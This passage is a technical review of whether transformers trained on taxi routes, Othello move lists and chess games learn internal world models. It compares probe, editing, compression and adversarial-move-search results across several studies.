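The results differ mainly because the two studies read the position differently. Vafa and colleagues used a trained probe, which can learn to ignore activity unrelated to position. Beckmann and colleagues compared the activations with each intersection's average, which works only if the position signal stands out from everything else. When they tried both methods on the shortest-path model in a separate experiment, a trained probe scored 92.3%, close to the original result, while the comparison with averages scored 53.9%. The figure of 0.19 is lower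 still, probably because it comes from a test on longer rides.

Both numbers can be correct because the position is present in the activations, but not as a clear, separate signal. The trained probe read the position more accurately, but its directions were less effective for changing it. When Beckmann and colleagues tried to teleport the taxi by editing the shortest-path model's activations, the probe's directions worked in 20.5% of scenes, while directions computed from averages worked in 35.5%.

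The evidence for a map is also much weaker for this model. The average activations gave the exact legal moves for only 18.1% of intersections, and the street probes found the right next intersection for 23.5% of queries. The low street score does not prove that the streets are missing, because similar probes identified even the current intersection only half the time at held-out locations. But it gives no reason to think that the model has a good map and only fails to track its position.

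### Training the network to predict its own next state

An ordinary transformer has to predict the next token, but nothing in its training requires it to summarize the history in a compact state. Next-latent prediction, the method of Teoh and colleagues, adds such a requirement. Write hₜ for the network's last-layer activations after t tokens, and xₜ₊₁ for the token that follows. During training, a small extra network g learns to predict the next activations from the current ones and the new token:

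g(hₜ, xₜ₊₁) ≈ hₜ₊₁.

The training loss adds two penalties to the usual one for wrong next-token predictions. One grows with the distance between the activations g predicts and the actual ones, and the other with the difference between the token probabilities they produce. In the taxi experiment, g also had to predict up to eight steps ahead by taking its own output as input. The finished model runs without g.

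Teoh and colleagues prove that if the next-token predictions and g are both exact, hₜ is a belief state, a summary that predicts the rest of the sequence as well as the full history does. This follows because hₜ gives the probabilities of the next token, g uses that token to compute hₜ₊₁, and repeating these steps gives the probability of every continuation. An automaton processes a string in much the same way.

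Under the theorem, two Nerode-equivalent prefixes can have different activations. In the corridor, for example, hₜ could also record whether the walker had ever visited cell 4 and still be a belief state. Exact next-token prediction would also be enough on its own to recover the state, if every legal move had nonzero probability in the data. The case for the method therefore depends on how it affects networks that still make errors.

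Teoh and colleagues compared it with three other training methods on the random walks, testing only destinations at most 50 moves away:

| Training method | Compression | Random detours completed | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 0.65 | 85% | 160.1 |
| Several future tokens, predicted separately | 0.64 | 95% | 57.7 |
| Several future tokens, predicted jointly | 0.32 | 87% | 215.8 |
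| Next-latent prediction | 0.71 | 95% | 52.7 |

The effective rank is roughly the number of directions over which the activations spread, so a lower rank means a more compact representation. But compactness did not guarantee a good compression score. Predicting several tokens separately cut the rank by almost two-thirds and left the compression score unchanged.

When Beckmann and colleagues retested the models with the original benchmark code, the compression score was 0.556 for next-latent prediction and 0.523 for next-token training, a gap about half the size of the original. The benefit was clearer in the activations, where the street probes' accuracy rose from 81.9% to 94.8% and a wrong intersection had the strongest signal less than half as often.

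### Predicting several tokens without inventing shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues found that training a model to predict several future tokens makes it treat histories that lead to the same future as similar, even when their next moves should differ. In a toy world with only two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E, training a simple linear model to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the move from A to D, which never appeared in the data. Both C and D lead to E, so the model learned to favour either one as a step towards E.

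Their remedy, latent semantic enhancement, adds two penalties. The first, as in next-latent prediction, trains the network to predict the activations it will compute after reading the true intermediate tokens. This ties a prediction several steps ahead to the route that leads there. The second keeps the predicted activations close to the network's vector for the target token.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on the shortest-path taxi data, predicting up to eight tokens ahead:

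| Measure | Next token only | Eight tokens | Eight tokens with enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position probe | 0.926 | 0.964 | 0.967 |
| Compression | 0.108 | 0.114 | 0.143 |
| Distinction precision | 0.357 | 0.293 | 0.285 |
| Distinction recall | 0.210 | 0.182 | 0.201 |
| Rides completed with random detours on 1% of moves | 0.692 | 0.716 | 0.733 |

Compression improved only slightly, by about twice its standard error, while distinction precision fell by twice as much as compression rose. The new model is slightly better at treating equivalent histories alike but worse at finding the continuations that separate different ones. A version that predicted only four tokens ahead was better balanced, scoring 0.135 on compression, 0.327 on distinction precision and 0.213 on recall.

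Changing the training routes had a much larger effect than either method. In the original experiments, the compression score was 0.10 for shortest paths and 0.50 for random walks. Beckmann and colleagues found far clearer maps in all three random-walk networks they examined than in the two trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths. They suggest adding training rides in which the taxi is still far from its destination after many moves, since most of the illegal moves occur in that situation.

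## Board-state probes and behavioral failures in Othello models

Two findings about Othello models come from different networks, though they seem to contradict each other as the taxi results do. *Emergent World Representations* reports that a network trained only on lists of moves represents the board in its activations and uses that representation to predict legal moves. Vafa and colleagues report that an Othello network almost never accepts the same continuations after two openings that lead to the same board. The network whose activations encode the board more clearly also does far better on the behavioral tests.

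### Two networks with the same design

An Othello game starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares, and Black moves first. A player must place each new disc so that an unbroken straight line of one or more opposing discs lies between it and another of the player's discs. The enclosed discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn, and the game ends when neither player can move. The training data list only the squares played and do not mark missed turns, so even whose turn it is depends on the board.

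The original study trained two networks of the same design. The championship model learned from about 112,000 tournament games, and the synthetic model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. On the next-move test, the championship model had an error rate of 5.17%, compared with 0.01% for the synthetic model.

### Reading and editing the board

The first probes classified each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe does this with weighted sums of the activations, while a nonlinear one first passes them through a small extra layer. The table gives the lowest error rate that *Emergent World Representations* found at any layer:

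| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The move list shows which squares have discs, about 53% of them in an average position. A probe that identified those squares and guessed each disc's colour at random would misclassify about 26% of the board, without any knowledge of the game. The nonlinear probe did much better on both trained networks. It misclassified about one square per board on the synthetic model. On the championship model it misclassified six, which is nearly one disc in five if all the errors concern colour.

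The two networks differ greatly in both their illegal-move rates and their probe results, although Vafa and colleagues write that existing measures show the networks performing similarly.

To test whether the synthetic model uses the board state that the probe reads, the researchers chose one disc in a game in progress and adjusted the model's activations until the probe read that disc as the other colour. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the model's N most probable moves, counting as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 cases, editing reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where legal play could never produce the edited board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Every illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means that at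 most 6% of cases contained any error.

The same technique can show which discs influence a prediction. In the synthetic model, these were almost exclusively the discs that made the move legal, but in the championship model many other discs also had an influence, which the paper attributes to strategy.

Because the linear probes were so inaccurate, the paper concluded that the network stores the board in an essentially nonlinear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* showed that the probes had been trained on the wrong labels. A linear probe trained on the synthetic model's activations to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player at that step, was right 99.6% of the time, while one trained to classify squares as black, white or empty never exceeded 75%. The network represents a black disc as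 "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so no single direction in the activations represents black throughout a game.

These labels also made editing simpler. Adding a "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations changed a disc's colour with an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as with the original method. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, rebuilt the linear probes and also achieved near-perfect edits.

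Nerode equivalence helps explain why the relative labels suit the task. If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the same continuations remain legal, so the two positions count as one state. The labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" describe both positions identically, while colour labels differ on every disc. The first linear probes therefore failed because they were trained to recover absolute colour, which legal moves do not depend on.

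### The behavioral scores

Vafa and colleagues ran their tests on the same two networks, with an acceptance threshold of 0.01:

| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

They also replaced some of each network's chosen moves with other legal moves, as in the taxi detours. The table gives the share of games that stayed legal to the end:

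| Detours | Network | 0% of moves | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Championship | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Random | Synthetic | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Adversarial | Championship | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | Synthetic | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

For the synthetic model, the results of the probes, edits and behavioral tests agree, and its behavioral scores are close to perfect. Later studies of the board inside "OthelloGPT" mostly use this model. The behavioral failures occur in the championship model, whose board was always harder to read.

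Later papers can blur this distinction. The championship model's illegal moves and probe errors show that neither its legality nor its board decoding was near-perfect. Yet *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites that model's failures as evidence that both can be near-perfect in a network that has probably memorized patterns.

### Why the championship model scores so badly

The compression score of 0.00 exaggerates how differently the championship model treats two openings that lead to the same board, because a pair fails if the model rejects even one token. From an early position, the 30 continuations contain roughly 1,500 moves. If the model classified 99.7% of them the same way after both openings, with the mismatches scattered at random, only about 1% of pairs would pass.

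Tournament games make mismatches more likely because, like expert chess games, they don't show whether an unplayed move is illegal or just bad. A good predictor gives many legal moves probabilities close to the threshold, so a small difference between two histories can change whether a move is accepted.

Distinction recall is lower for the same reason. The Othello test draws random legal continuations from the first board and looks for those that are illegal from the second. These random continuations include many moves that an expert would never make.

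Detour tests do not depend on the threshold because they use only the network's top choice, and here the championship model clearly does make illegal moves. But its score of 5% at a detour rate of 10% is about what would be expected from its ordinary error rate. If each of 60 predictions independently has a 5.17% chance of being illegal, only 4% of games will contain no illegal move.

The score of 1.00 without detours is surprising, but it may reflect only a few different games, because a network that always plays its top choice follows the same line every time from a given opening. At a detour rate of 1%, about 55% of 60-move games contain no detour. The championship model completed 66% of games when detours were random and 70% when they were adversarial, so it must have completed some games that contained detours. Vafa and colleagues' claim that it "fails immediately" when they add detours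 is therefore too strong.

Another difference between the networks is the amount of training data. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on different numbers of games: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The table gives the range of illegal top predictions for the versions that had no earlier training on text:

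| Training games | Championship | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 21–50% | 36–74% |
| 20,000 | 5–18% | 24–38% |
| 200,000 | not available | 14–21% |
| 2 million | not available | 8–16% |
| Full training set | 4–6% | under 0.1% |

With 20,000 training games, all seven models made fewer illegal predictions when trained on championship games than on random synthetic ones. The full championship set, with well under 200,000 games, also gave lower error rates than 200,000 random games. The comparison is not entirely fair, because each model was tested on the kind of games it trained on, and championship games resemble one another more than random games do. Still, it shows that a model trained on random games needs a great many of them to become nearly error-free.

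Vafa and colleagues conclude that models trained on random or synthetic data recover more structure than those trained on real data. For Othello, their comparison cannot separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount. Training a network on 112,000 random games and running the same tests would be a simple control. If that network also failed, the small training set would be at least part of the reason. A network can learn a board from human games, since *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) found a linearly readable and editable board in a chess model trained on non-synthetic games.

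Like next-move accuracy, a probe's score on ordinary games can hide failures after unusual moves. *Emergent World Representations* also split its probe data by position, so positions from one game could appear in both the training and test sets. Cao and colleagues split theirs by game and still read the synthetic model's board with 99.4% accuracy, so this overlap does not explain the good results for that model. To compare probe results with the compression test on the championship model, a researcher would need to run the board probe on the random openings used in that test.

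### What the seven models have in common

Yuan and Søgaard offer two further kinds of evidence. In one test, models trained on all the synthetic games had to produce two moves in a row, and their error rates were 2.8–5.5%, compared with less than 0.1% for single moves. Yuan and Søgaard see this as a limit on the models' ability to plan, but producing a legal move requires no planning. If a model added a legal first move to the game before predicting the second, it would face another single-move problem, and the total error rate should stay below about 0.2%. The much higher rate probably depends on how the models generated the two moves, so it is weak evidence that they lack the board state.

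In the other test, Yuan and Søgaard fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's and measured how closely the mapped activations matched the second model's. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, ranged from 0.69 to 0.97. Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for a world model than earlier probes gave.

However, the comparison is between models, not between a model and the true board. The models compared were also trained on only 20,000 games, and their top predictions were illegal between 5% and 38% of the time. Their activations could match because the models share the same mistakes, or because they all encode something simpler, such as the number of moves played.

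### A readable board may not be the one in use

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found a board representation that a probe could read but the network did not use. The study trained Othello networks of several sizes. Even the smallest, with one layer, picked a legal move about 95% of the time. A linear probe read the board from its activations about as well as from the first layer of the larger networks. But when the researchers edited the board encoded in the one-layer network's activations, its moves did not change to match.

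A network can therefore reach 95% legality without using the linearly readable board to choose its moves. The championship model's top predictions are legal at almost the same rate, so neither this rate nor a successful probe shows that it relies on a board. The effects of single discs on its predictions are better evidence, although they do not show how often it gets the whole board right.

*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) shows, using variants of Othello, that failed edits can be hard to interpret. The researchers changed the rule for placing discs, the rule for flipping them, or both. Under the standard rules, every editing method worked. In variants without flipping, a single probe could still read the board at every step, but editing with it failed when the placement rule also changed. Another method, based on a map fitted from boards to activations, could edit single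 discs, but only if the researchers fitted the map to just one point in the game.

If discs never flip but the normal placement rule remains, each square determines the colour of its disc, so the training games contain no information about what would be legal if that disc had the other colour. A network could predict every legal move in such a game and respond unpredictably to an edit that changes a disc's colour. A failed edit is therefore strongest as evidence when the rules, as seen in the training games, clearly cover the edited board.

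The results of editing experiments also depend on the editing method. In chess, *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features that are mostly inactive at any one time. The paper reports that linear-probe edits succeeded 88% of the time and autoencoder edits 41%. An experimenter who had tried only autoencoders might have concluded that the network made little use of its board representation.

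### Can many local rules make up one board?

The synthetic model seems to use its board representation, but may not compute it the way a programmer would. Researchers who analyzed the network in 2024 found many rules, each about a few squares, and described them as a "bag of heuristics". This raised doubts about whether the network has a model of the game or only a large set of such rules.

The network could not easily update the board one move at a time. Each layer receives input only from the layers below, so the early layers at one move cannot use the board that the late layers worked out at the previous move. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* notes that a transformer would need as many layers as a game has moves to update the board recursively. A game has up to 60 moves, and the network has only eight layers.

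*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the rules found in 2024. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a certain neuron pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning belonging to the player who has just moved. This is correct if the move captured B4 and C4 using a disc on D4. But if D4 is empty and A4 was legal because of discs in another direction, nothing in the row flips. The rule then pushes the representation the wrong way, and other parts of the network have to outweigh it.

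Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, at most four splits deep, to predict the neuron's activity from the contents of each square, the latest move and the discs that move flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

They then replaced these neurons with their trees, and the network's predictions stayed accurate. Removing the neurons or fixing them at their average activity sharply reduced accuracy. In a more specific test, they chose a pattern that makes a move legal and switched off the neurons that seemed to detect it. The move's probability fell to below 1% of its original value in 5.8% of cases, compared with 1.5% when a different pattern made the same move legal. Outside the central area of the board, the figures were 7.7% and 0.76%.

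These neurons therefore perform part of the computation that their trees describe. But the move usually remained fairly probable without them, so the network must also identify it in other ways. The trees miss rules with five or more conditions. Singh and colleagues also cite evidence of circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones and do not follow simple rules.

Local rules can be exact. Othello's rule for legal moves is equivalent to a list of local patterns, each consisting of an empty square, then one or more opposing discs in a line, then one of the player's own discs. The 60 playable squares have 960 such patterns, or 16 per square on average. A system that checks all 960 at once and allows a move whenever it finds a match will be exactly right if it has the correct board. One would therefore expect a network that applies the rule in parallel to have neurons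 that detect individual patterns.

Rules such as the one about A4 are different because they can be wrong. A collection of fallible rules could still add up to the correct board in every game if their errors always cancelled out. It would then meet the definition of recovery, just as the corridor device does by recounting the moves without ever storing a cell. But two histories that lead to the same board can trigger different rules, so if some errors remained, the network would sometimes treat those histories differently. Its compression score of 0.98 shows that this rarely changes a verdict after the openings in the test.

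Cao and colleagues looked later in the game, collecting 1,000 positions between moves 10 and 34 in which the next move flipped exactly one disc. For each, they found another legal move by the same player that left that disc alone. They then compared how strongly a board probe favoured one colour over the other for that disc after each move. The difference averaged 14 logits, a change in the odds by a factor of about a million, so whatever rules the network uses, their combined effect on the disc is the one Othello requires.

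### Late-game errors in the synthetic model

When Cao and colleagues had the synthetic model play 1,000 games, sampling each move from its own probabilities, 11.5% of the games still contained an illegal move. They also report that the probability of an illegal move reaches 7.1% at move 58. In the main text this sounds like the chance of an error on that move, but their appendix defines it as the chance of an error at any point up to then.

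Both figures are cumulative, but they differ because the 7.1% is an average over only the games that are still legal. It also skips positions where a player has to miss a turn. The 11.5% counts every game, so it is the better estimate of how often the network breaks the rules.

These numbers are compatible with the network's 0.01% error rate on the next-move test. An 11.5% chance over 58 moves is an average of about 0.2% per move. If ten moves are legal with a probability of nearly 10% each, and all the illegal moves together have 0.2%, the top prediction is always legal and the network passes the next-move test. Sampling from the probabilities will still produce an illegal move about once in 500 turns, and a game has almost 60 turns.

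The behavioral tests also tend to miss such errors. Detours use the top prediction, and the compression and distinction tests ignore any move with a probability of 0.01 or less. If the illegal moves have a combined probability of 0.002, each is well below that threshold. So the network can nearly recover Othello at a threshold of 0.01 but fail the stricter definition, which requires every illegal move to have probability zero.

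The error rate averages 0.2% but could be higher in certain positions, most plausibly late in the game. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* found that the board probe becomes less accurate towards the end. From about move 30, the network also increasingly often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probe can read the whole board. Late in the game, few empty squares remain and most of them may be legal moves, so the network could be relying largely on a simpler rule.

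The network still uses the board at that point. Editing the board after move 30 reduced the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112. The paper suggests that the network may have several ways of finding legal moves, or may make a rough guess early on and refine it with the board in later layers.

Part of the drop in probe accuracy may come from the labels. The paper assigns "mine" and "yours" by whether the move number is odd or even, which is wrong once a player has missed a turn. A network that correctly tracked the player to move would then appear to have every disc's colour reversed. Cao and colleagues avoid this by replaying each game to find out whose turn it is. Their linear probe averages 99.4% accuracy per square over whole games, but if errors were independent, it would get all 64 squares right on only 68% of boards.

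Cao and colleagues also tested whether the network's activations reveal illegal moves. They replaced a legal move in a game with an illegal one and trained a linear probe to tell the two apart, with 89% accuracy. A simpler score, based only on how far the activations shift from one move to the next, was higher for the illegal move in 68% of comparisons with a legal one. With the best of eight sparse autoencoders, this rose to about 75%. The activations therefore carry information about legality, but Cao and colleagues leave open whether the network uses it to avoid illegal moves.

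The compression test could examine the late game directly if each pair came from a single game rather than two separate random games. A tester could swap two moves by the same player and keep the original and reordered histories as a pair whenever the new order is legal and produces the same board with the same player to move. If the network's local rules leave errors that depend on move order, these pairs should reveal them, especially at a threshold well below 0.01.

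## Searching for legal sequences that make a chess model break the rules

Most of the tests so far draw their prefixes at random, so they estimate how often a model fails. If a model fails on a share r of the prefixes, N independent draws miss every failure with probability

(1 − r)ᴺ.

If a model's failure rate is one in a million, 10,000 random draws have a 99% chance of revealing no failures. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) uses this calculation to explain how random testing can miss an error in a world model that still does damage. A planner that relies on the model may choose actions that lead to the region where the model is wrong.

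Balogh and Jelasity searched for legal chess games that lead a model to an illegal reply, to test whether it can fail at all. One such game proves that the model has not recovered the rules. Finding none does not prove that it has, unless the search covers every legal game.

### Soundness and completeness

A model is sound if it never produces an invalid move, and complete if it can produce every valid one. Balogh and Jelasity test soundness only, and they apply it to the move the model actually plays. Write top(s) for the model's most probable move after history s, and W(s) for the set of legal moves. The model is sound if

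top(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal history s after which some move is legal.

Soundness applies the next-move test to every legal prefix instead of a sample. It requires much less than recovering the state, because a model needs to produce only one legal move in each position. For example, even the corridor model that always reverses its last step is sound.

Balogh and Jelasity leave out completeness, arguing that soundness is the most anyone can hope to learn from samples. They base this argument on two theorems about a learner that sees only valid strings.

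The first is E. Mark Gold's, from 1967. Suppose a learner sees legal walks from a corridor and must work out its length, which may be endless or any number of cells from two upwards. An adversary chooses the order of the walks. It shows walks from the two-cell corridor until the learner guesses "two", which a successful learner must eventually do because the corridor might have only two cells. The adversary then adds walks that reach cell 3 until the learner guesses "three", and so on. If every possible walk eventually appears, the true corridor is the endless one, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often and never settles. The endless corridor has no finite automaton, but the same argument works for prepaid meters that permit one step, two steps and so on, plus one with no limit, all of which have finite automata.

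Producing valid strings is easier than identifying their source. The walks RL, RLRL and RLRLRL are legal in every corridor on the list, so a learner can generate new legal walks forever without knowing the length. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that some learner can eventually do this for any list of infinite candidate languages L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. After t examples, the learner does the following:

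1. Take the first t candidates and discard any that lacks one of the examples.
2. Of the rest, keep each candidate that lies inside every surviving candidate before it on the list.
3. Output a new string from the last one kept.

Suppose the true language is number z on the list. Any earlier candidate that doesn't contain the true language lacks at least one of its strings, and drops out once that string appears. After all such candidates have dropped out, step 2 keeps the true language whenever t is at least z. The last candidate kept is then either the true language or a subset of it, so every output is valid. But the subset may be small and may keep shrinking, so the learner can end up sound but far from complete.

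A chess model also has to continue whatever game it is given. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to learners that must continue a given prompt, under some conditions, but show that no fixed number of examples is enough, even with only two candidate languages. In their example, both languages contain every string that begins with a. One also contains the strings of odd length that begin with b, and the other contains those of even length. A learner that has seen only strings beginning with a cannot know how to continue from b. A chess model trained on sensible openings faces a similar problem when a game begins with moves that make no sense.

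Even without prompts, the number of examples needed can be very large. *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2025) shows that 2²⁵ examples, or about 34 million, are always enough for two candidate automata with five states each and a two-letter alphabet. For three candidates the bound rises to 2¹²⁵, and the paper constructs families of languages for which the number of examples needed grows about this fast. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) finds that letting the learner query whether particular strings are valid can sometimes reduce such bounds exponentially.

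The theorems are a good reason not to expect a chess model to be complete by default, especially one trained on expert games, but they don't prove that it can't be. Gold's theorem rules out a single learner that works for every regular language. If the learner knows that the world has at most 5,000 states, there are finitely many candidates, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that identification in the limit is then possible. Gold's setting also ignores frequencies, which can be evidence that a move is illegal. If a walker chooses among the legal moves with equal probability and never goes right in a hundred visits to cell 4, there is almost certainly a wall to the right of that cell.

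### Five ways to choose White's moves

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models of 86 million parameters each, using six sets of games and four training methods. Three sets contain random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The other three contain, respectively, 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games between Stockfish and other chess engines, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

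The first of four training methods is ordinary next-token prediction. The second trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all legal tokens, which gives it far more information about the rules than a game record does. The third and fourth are the same two methods with a board probe trained jointly with the model.

In each test game, the attacker plays White and always moves legally, while the model replies as Black with its most probable move. The attack succeeds if the model makes an illegal move or declares the game over when it isn't. Each model faces 1,000 different openings of ten moves from its own training data. The attacker then chooses White's moves in one of five ways:

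- a random legal move
- the legal move that the model itself ranks highest
- the legal move that the model ranks lowest, as in the adversarial detours for taxis
- the move after which a board probe misreads the position most badly
- the move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.

The last strategy is the only one that looks ahead for an error. For each legal move a, it computes

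max M(b | s, a) over all illegal replies b,

where M is the model's probability for the reply, and plays the move with the largest value.

On ordinary test games, the models trained on the three largest datasets make between 99.75% and 99.98% legal moves. The table shows how often each strategy succeeded against two of them, both trained on next-token prediction:

| White's move | 10 million random games | Lichess, familiar openings | Lichess, after 60 unfamiliar moves |
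|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.3% | 10.7% | 49.5% |
| Model's first choice | 17.2% | 28.7% | 35.1% |
| Model's last choice | 51.6% | about 7% | 37.4% |
| Worst for the probe | 54.1% | about 6% | 24.5% |
| Best for an illegal reply | 97.2% | about 39% | 86.4% |

### What the success rates measure

The 97.2% includes two kinds of failure. The model made an illegal move in 44.5% of games and wrongly declared the game over in 50.2%. The paper's breakdown doesn't account for the remaining few per cent. Wrongly declaring the game over also breaks the rules, but it is a different mistake from making an illegal move.

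Even the 44.5% is far higher than the model's ordinary error rate would lead us to expect. In test games, 0.14% of the model's moves are illegal. Attacked games last about 51 moves after the opening, and the model makes about 26 of them, so at its usual rate it would make an illegal move in fewer than 4% of games. The search finds positions where errors are much more common than average.

The Lichess model looks sturdier when games start from familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a model trained on good moves keeps returning the game to familiar positions. To test this, they replaced the familiar openings with random legal moves. The strongest strategy then succeeded in 66.7% of games after 20 random moves, 78.5% after 40 and 86.4% after 60. This supports their explanation and suggests that the 39% figure mostly reflected where the games began.

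The Lichess model learned its false endings from its training data, in which about 70% of the human games stop before the rules require it, usually because a player resigned. When White played the model's first choice of move, 3.0% of games ended in an illegal move and 21.2% in a false ending. Predicting that a human will resign fits the data, so the false endings are weak evidence of how well the model has learned the rules.

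The final success rates for the models trained on all legal tokens are misleading in another way. With 10 million random games, this method produced a model that failed in 90.0% of games in which White played its first choice, compared with 17.2% for ordinary training. But those games lasted 125 moves on average, compared with 47 for ordinary training. The training games stop at 150 moves, and many models become unreliable as soon as a game runs longer than that.

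Balogh and Jelasity take this as evidence that the models lack a representation of the board that works for games of any length. But these models use the GPT-2 design, which learns a separate vector for each sequence position, and the vectors for positions beyond the limit were never trained. When Balogh and Jelasity repeated the study with the LLaMA design, which encodes sequence position differently, some models kept making legal moves past move 150. The late failures still count against soundness, but the untrained vectors could be causing them, rather than a faulty representation of the board.

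The LLaMA models were otherwise no more robust. Starting from familiar openings, the strongest strategy made the model trained on 10 million random games break the rules 97.9% of the time and the model trained on Lichess games 65.9% of the time.

The strategy looks only one reply ahead, so all these rates are lower limits on how often an attacker could force an error, and a deeper search would presumably raise them. A variant that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies raised the success rate against the original Lichess model from about 39% to 48.1%.

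### Does the model use the board that the probe reads?

Balogh and Jelasity also attached a linear board probe to the last layer of each model. They conclude that in most of the models, the board state the probe decodes has no causal role in predicting moves. Their evidence comes from training, the attacks and a comparison of gradients. This conclusion conflicts with the editing experiments on Othello.

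Training a probe jointly with the model made the probe almost perfect but did not make the model sounder. With 10 million random games, the strongest strategy succeeded 97.6% of the time with the joint probe and 97.2% without it. Choosing moves to confuse the probe made the probe misread the board, but often led to fewer rule violations than choosing moves at random.

They then checked whether the illegal moves from those probe-confusing games were legal on the board that the probe read. For the models trained on the three largest datasets, only 2% to 19% were. (The paper's text describes the figures the other way round, but the table's caption gives this reading, which is the only one that fits the conclusion.) So most of these models' illegal moves also broke the rules on the board that the probe found in their activations.

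This is good evidence that most of these errors did not come from an incorrect internal board, at least as the probe decodes it. It is weaker evidence that the model does not use the board. A model could have every piece in the right place but fail to account for a check, and its move would then be illegal on both the true board and the probe's board. Moving a piece that cannot legally move, for instance because the king is in check, was among the most common errors in every model. The taxi model similarly made mistakes in using an accurate map. The percentages also need a baseline, since most conceivable moves are illegal on any board, including one the probe has decoded incorrectly.

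The gradient comparison is less informative. For a given position, the gradient of a loss is the direction in which a small change to the activations would raise that loss fastest. Balogh and Jelasity computed the last-layer gradients of the next-token loss and the probe's loss. The average cosine between the two was between 0 and 0.034, so the directions were almost perpendicular. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the two tasks rely on independent parts of the representation.

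But nearly all pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) puts the typical size of the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions at about 1/√d. For these models, which have 768 dimensions, that is about 0.036. Random cosines would average to zero over many games, so the study's highest values may reflect a slight alignment.

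The two gradients would also differ in a model that used the board for every move. For example, if the walker in a corridor model is in cell 2 and the next recorded move happens to be R, the next-token gradient concerns making R more likely than L, while the probe's gradient concerns making "cell 2" more likely than the other cells. These directions need not align, even if the model works out its legal moves from the cell. And once a joint probe is nearly perfect, almost no error remains, so the direction of its gradient means little.

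The choice of layer is a more serious problem. Only the output step remains after the last layer, so the model may already have finished using the board by then. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* reports the effect of editing different layers in an eight-layer chess model trained on 16 million Lichess games. Each edit deleted a piece from the board encoded in the activations, and the test was whether the model's next moves were legal without that piece. With no edit, 41.0% of the moves were legal. Editing layer 5 alone raised this to 85.5%, while editing only the last layer gave 42.5%. Testing only the last layer would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that the model did not use its board.

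*MetaOthello* (2026) gives the same explanation for Othello networks, that an edit at the last layer can change the output but not the earlier computation. Li and colleagues add that several layers may build and use the board together, so controlling it can require edits in more than one layer. Balogh and Jelasity made no such edits. Their results show that the last-layer reading is a poor guide to the model's errors, but do not show whether earlier layers use a board.

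### What the search gains and gives up

The search needs only a program that lists the legal moves, not an acceptance threshold or a finite automaton, and it produces a specific game that anyone can replay. But against the model trained on 10 million random games, the strongest strategy took about 29 seconds per game on one Nvidia H100 processor, compared with less than a second for playing the model's first choice.

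The search does not test whether the model merges histories that lead to the same state. No search could make the corridor model that reverses its last step produce an illegal move, although it predicts L after R and R after RRL, two histories that lead to the same state. The search also would not detect that a chess model never castled, as long as the model always had another legal move to play.

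An attacker could fill part of this gap by searching over pairs of reordered histories, like the swapped moves suggested for Othello, for the pair where the model's next-move probabilities differ most. Someone would still have to decide how large a difference counts as an error.

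## Learning an unknown automaton by asking queries

All the tests so far need the rules of the world, given either as an automaton or as a program that lists the legal moves. Some worlds have neither, and even when the rules are known, a researcher may want to see which states the model itself distinguishes. Automata learning handles both cases by building a state machine from answers about individual strings. Most methods are based on L*, which Dana Angluin published in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987).

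In L*, a learner that starts with only the alphabet queries a teacher. The learner can ask whether a string is in the language (a membership query) or whether a proposed automaton, called its hypothesis, is correct (an equivalence query). The teacher answers an equivalence query by either confirming the hypothesis or returning a counterexample.

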